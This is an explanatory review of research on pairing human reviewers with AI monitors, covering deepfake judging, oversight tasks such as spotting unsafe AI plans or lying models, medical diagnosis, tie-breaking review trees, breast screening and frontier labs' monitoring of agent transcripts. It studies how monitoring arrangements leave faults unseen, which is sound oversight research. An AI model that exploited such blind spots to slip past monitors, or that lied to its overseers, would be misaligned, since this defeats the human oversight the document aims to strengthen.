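Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested people and AI models on the same images. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in small legal disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food, and had six image generators each imitate every photo. Each of 136 untrained volunteers judged 20 images, and four AI models judged all 1,400.

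The models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models. The correlation between people and any one model was only 0.26 to 0.34. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, about four times the 9.9% that independent errors would produce.

Much of the overlap in the models' errors comes from differences between the image generators. On average, the models caught 97.6% of one generator's fakes but only 5.9% of another's. Even if the models had erred independently within each generator's images, all four would still have missed about 29% of the fakes.

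The low correlation with people is harder to interpret. The volunteers gave 1,308 usable verdicts on 1,200 fakes, so the human answer on a typical fake came from one or two people. One person's lapses lower the correlation with any other judge, including other people. Still, some of the differences look real. A volunteer rejected a fake of burnt toast on a plate with fresh tomatoes because nobody would serve burnt food that way, while all four models confidently called it a real photograph.

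When Tan and colleagues compared the majority verdicts of people and models, people were right and the models wrong on 18.8% of images, while the models were right and people wrong on 10.4%. Both were wrong on 15.2%, so even someone who always knew which verdict to trust would be right on 84.8% of images.

The study didn't test a rule for combining the verdicts, but its figures allow a rough estimate for the any-flag rule, which flags an image if either the person or the model calls it fake. One person caught 65% of the fakes and the best model caught 58%. If their errors were independent within each generator's images, the two together would catch about 80%. People also called 36% of the real photographs fake, while the models called none fake, so the pair would raise as many false alarms as a person alone and many more than a model alone.

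In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on tasks closer to AI oversight, such as deciding whether an AI's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. They collected answers from 416 paid raters to 3,957 questions. Panels of three were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. People's errors were less correlated with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's were with those of Google's Gemini (0.60).

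Someone who always knew whether to trust the panel or Sonnet would have been right 78.0% of the time. Independent errors would have allowed 87%. The panels were right on about 76% of the questions that Sonnet got right, but on only 36.7% of those it got wrong. People can therefore correct many of a model's errors, but a clinic shouldn't expect them to do as well on those cases as they do on average. (Shi and colleagues chose tasks that models found hard, so a good monitor would be wrong less often than Sonnet was here.)

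It is also hard to tell when to trust the human answer and when to trust the AI's. The researchers tried using confidence to choose between them in 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and sources. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, average accuracy was 0.3 points lower than that of the better single source. Sonnet's stated confidence was only a moderate guide. It was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time.

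Telling a model to think differently from people doesn't reliably help either. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people's and language models' forecasting errors were positively correlated. The researchers tried several prompts meant to change this, including requests for contrarian reasoning, but the correlation became negative in only one of 12 tests.

### What people add when they name the fault

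Physicians often list the correct diagnosis when a language model misses it. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared the possible diagnoses that physicians and five language models listed for 2,133 written cases. When a model's list lacked the correct diagnosis, a single physician's list included it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model, and the combined list of five physicians included it 55% to 65% of the time.

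Mixed groups also did better than physician-only groups of the same size, as long as the model was one of the best two. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old. Newer models probably miss fewer diagnoses, and the diagnoses they still miss may be harder for physicians too.

Combining physicians and models helped partly because their answers named specific diseases. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they often named different diseases, so votes for wrong answers were scattered while votes for the right one added up. A yes-or-no verdict on a draft lacks this advantage, because two reviewers who wrongly approve it give the same wrong answer. A clinic would therefore do better to ask both its doctors and its monitor to name the fault in a draft.

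Reviews of scientific papers show a similar division of labour. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared human reviews of 70 papers with the combined comments of three AI systems. On average, people and AI both commented on 7.2 paragraphs per paper, only people commented on 9.0, and only AI commented on 14.7. People wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as whether its idea was new. The AI systems concentrated on technical details.

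This doesn't show that people differ more from AI than from one another, since the human reviewers in Kim's study also raised mostly different points. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison counts paragraphs rather than confirmed faults, so some of the extra coverage may be false alarms.

### A second person who breaks ties

In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a simple way to combine people with an AI. One person and the AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides.

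The second person judges only the cases where the first person and the AI disagree, much as the third reader at Breast Screen Victoria settles disagreements between the first two. This gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and an AI, but with fewer human judgments.

Suppose each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability m, and their errors are independent. The procedure gives the right answer if the first person and the AI are both right, or if exactly one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one:

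P(right) = pm + p(1 − m)p + (1 − p)mp.

With p at 0.7 and m at 0.8, this is 56.0% + 9.8% + 16.8%, or 82.6%. The chance of needing the second person is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)m = 14% + 24% = 38%.

Each case therefore needs 1.38 people on average. A majority vote of three would be right 78.4% of the time and need an average of 2.42 people per case, even if the clinic called the third person only to break ties.

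In this example the tree also beats the AI alone, by 2.6 points. It would lose that lead if the AI were right more than about 84% of the time, because two people who are each right 70% of the time would then overturn more right answers than wrong ones.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets, covering skin cancer, deepfakes, forecasting and criminal rearrest. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a majority of three people and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. The AI alone was more accurate than the tree on all six datasets. The tree's advantage in these cases is that at least one person has agreed with every decision, which an organisation may need for legal or ethical reasons.

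### What happens when the AI is wrong

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compared the tree with the more common practice of showing people the AI's answer and letting them decide. They used ten datasets with 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people. The tree was more accurate in every dataset, by about 4.5 points overall. It needed the second person in roughly a fifth to a half of cases.

The tree did better mainly because people resist good advice. When the AI was right and a person's own answer was wrong, the person switched only 34% of the time. An independent tiebreaker sided with the AI more than twice as often. Even when people saw an explanation of the AI's answer, the tree still did better in 11 of 16 comparisons.

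The result reverses when the AI is wrong. People whose own answer was right kept it 80% of the time when the AI contradicted them, but tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. On cases the AI got wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than advice and 17 points less accurate than people working without AI. The people receiving advice had already found the right answer, whereas the tiebreakers had to start from scratch on a case that had misled the AI.

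The most important finding about the tree for oversight is that, once a monitor approves a faulty draft, the clinic stops it only if both doctors flag it. If the first doctor approves the draft, the clinic sends it, and if she flags it, the second doctor decides. With the 44% catch rate from the EduPanel example and independent errors, the tree would stop 19% of the faulty drafts that the monitor missed, while one doctor whose flag was final would stop 44%.

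Overall accuracy hides this weakness, especially when the AI is rarely wrong. The tree was about 10 points more accurate than advice where the AI was right and about 12 points less accurate where it was wrong. If those figures held for an AI that was right 99% of the time, the tree would do less harm overall unless a mistake on the remaining 1% of cases did almost 90 times as much harm as a mistake elsewhere. A missed blood clot could well be that much more harmful than a needless rewrite.

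A clinic can make the tree catch more by having its monitor flag more readily. Berger and colleagues point out that if the monitor flags everything, a flag from either doctor stops a draft. If it flags nothing, both doctors must flag a draft to stop it. A simpler remedy is to use the tiebreaker only when the monitor flags a draft that the first doctor approved. If the first doctor flags a draft that the monitor approved, the doctor's flag stands.

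### Three ways to divide the work

A monitor can screen all outputs and pass those it flags to people, judge in parallel with them, or advise them. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes similar options for mammograms: AI can sort the images before radiologists read them, act as an independent second reader, or mark suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The table compares these arrangements for 10,000 drafts, 100 of them faulty. The monitor catches 70% of faults and raises false alarms on 5% of sound drafts. Each doctor catches 44%, raises false alarms on 10%, and takes five minutes per draft. Errors are independent among faulty drafts and among sound ones. A doctor who receives advice responds to it as people did in *Beyond AI advice*.

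| Arrangement | Faults caught (of 100) | Caught among the 30 the monitor misses | False alarms | Doctor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 70 | 0 | 495 | 0 |
| Monitor screens, one doctor checks its flags | 31 | 0 | 50 | 47 |
| Monitor screens, any of three doctors can confirm a flag | 58 | 0 | 134 | 141 |
| Parallel, either the doctor or the monitor can stop a draft | 83 | 13 | 1,436 | 833 |
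| Parallel, a second doctor breaks ties | 54 | 6 | 188 | 953 |
| Monitor advises one doctor | 55 | 11 | 759 | 833 |

Screening takes the least human time, but doctors never see the 30 faulty drafts that the monitor passes. More or better doctors wouldn't catch them, because they are among the 9,435 drafts that nobody reads. Doctors can also dismiss the monitor's correct flags. The table probably exaggerates how many faults are lost this way, since a flag that points to a specific sentence makes the fault easier to see.

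The parallel arrangement with no tiebreaker catches the most faults, but it takes nearly 18 times as many hours as having one doctor check the flags, and it raises 1,436 false alarms. It may also catch fewer of the faults the monitor misses than the table shows. If those faults are harder for people too, and doctors catch only 22% of them, the 13 extra catches fall to about seven.

### When people see only what the monitor flags

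AI companies already screen on a very large scale. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of its internal AI agents' work each week. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags, and people then read about 50. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people see none of the other 998 or 999 through this process.

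Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, propose planting flaws throughout the agents' activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. Airport security similarly tests screeners by adding fake images of weapons to their X-ray displays. Apollo has planted flaws to test monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but we know of no published test of the people who check what those monitors flag.

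The process depends less on the monitor if people also give unflagged cases some ordinary review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, a US food-aid programme. When the AI detected a smaller share of errors, 17 jurisdictions met the study's target if reviewers checked only flagged cases, and 25 met it if they also checked unflagged ones. A clinic with less time could at least audit a random sample of unflagged drafts.

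Checking flags can also become harder as the monitor improves. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) studied people who checked matches made by face recognition algorithms. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but people were worse at recognising the ones that remained. At the strictest setting, untrained reviewers still caught about 80% of the false matches. However, their measured ability to tell false matches from true ones was only moderate, which under the standard bell-curve model implies that they would also have rejected over 40% of true matches.

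### Parallel review in breast screening

Breast screening offers the best real-world evidence on AI as an independent reader. In one Swedish study, a radiologist and an AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. The radiologists didn't see the AI's results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a mammogram with a high enough AI risk score went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had selected it, which amounts to two-stage review under an any-flag rule.

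Using AI as one of two readers can save time even though it causes more disagreements. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated this on 275,900 cases. The share of cases that needed another person to settle a disagreement rose from 3.3% to 12.3%, but total human workload fell by 30% to 45%. A clinic that has only one doctor read each draft wouldn't get this saving, because it has no second reader to replace.

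A monitor can also be used to decide how many people read each output. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which included about 80,000 women, an AI assigned high-risk mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one, and also gave the radiologists advice. About 90% of examinations needed only one reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The AI-supported group had 6.1 detected cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the group where two radiologists read without AI. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, and the reading workload was 44.3% lower in the AI-supported group.

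These results are encouraging for combining people with AI, but they measure the number of cancers found and can't show how often a radiologist noticed a cancer that the AI had rated as low risk. Clinics need the people who oversee a monitor to catch errors of this kind.

### When the monitor advises people

Advice from an AI can leave people's overall accuracy almost unchanged while making them worse at correcting the AI. Shi and colleagues showed some raters up to three possible answers from Sonnet, with a reason for each. Panels of these raters were right 61.7% of the time, close to the 62.5% for panels without help. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When Gemini instead split each question into smaller ones and answered most of them, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2%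 to 21.8%.

The researchers collected the answers in separate studies and can't show that they assigned raters at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the fall. Still, the medical trainees who had AI help while reading CT scans also missed more cancers, although their overall accuracy rose.

Advice can also make a doctor too confident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the AI's opinion as independent evidence even though it partly repeats her own, and so counts the shared evidence twice.

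Timing may explain why people resisted wrong advice better in *Beyond AI advice* than in Shi's study. In several of the datasets that Berger and colleagues used, people answered before they saw the AI's answer, while Shi's raters saw the AI's suggestions as they were still forming an opinion. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether it helps to have people judge first, and whether to show them the evidence a model found without its verdict. A clinic that wants its monitor to advise doctors could record each doctor's verdict before revealing the monitor's objections. If doctors could then add flags freely but needed a colleague's review to withdraw one, the monitor could help them find more faults without causing them to dismiss those they had already found.
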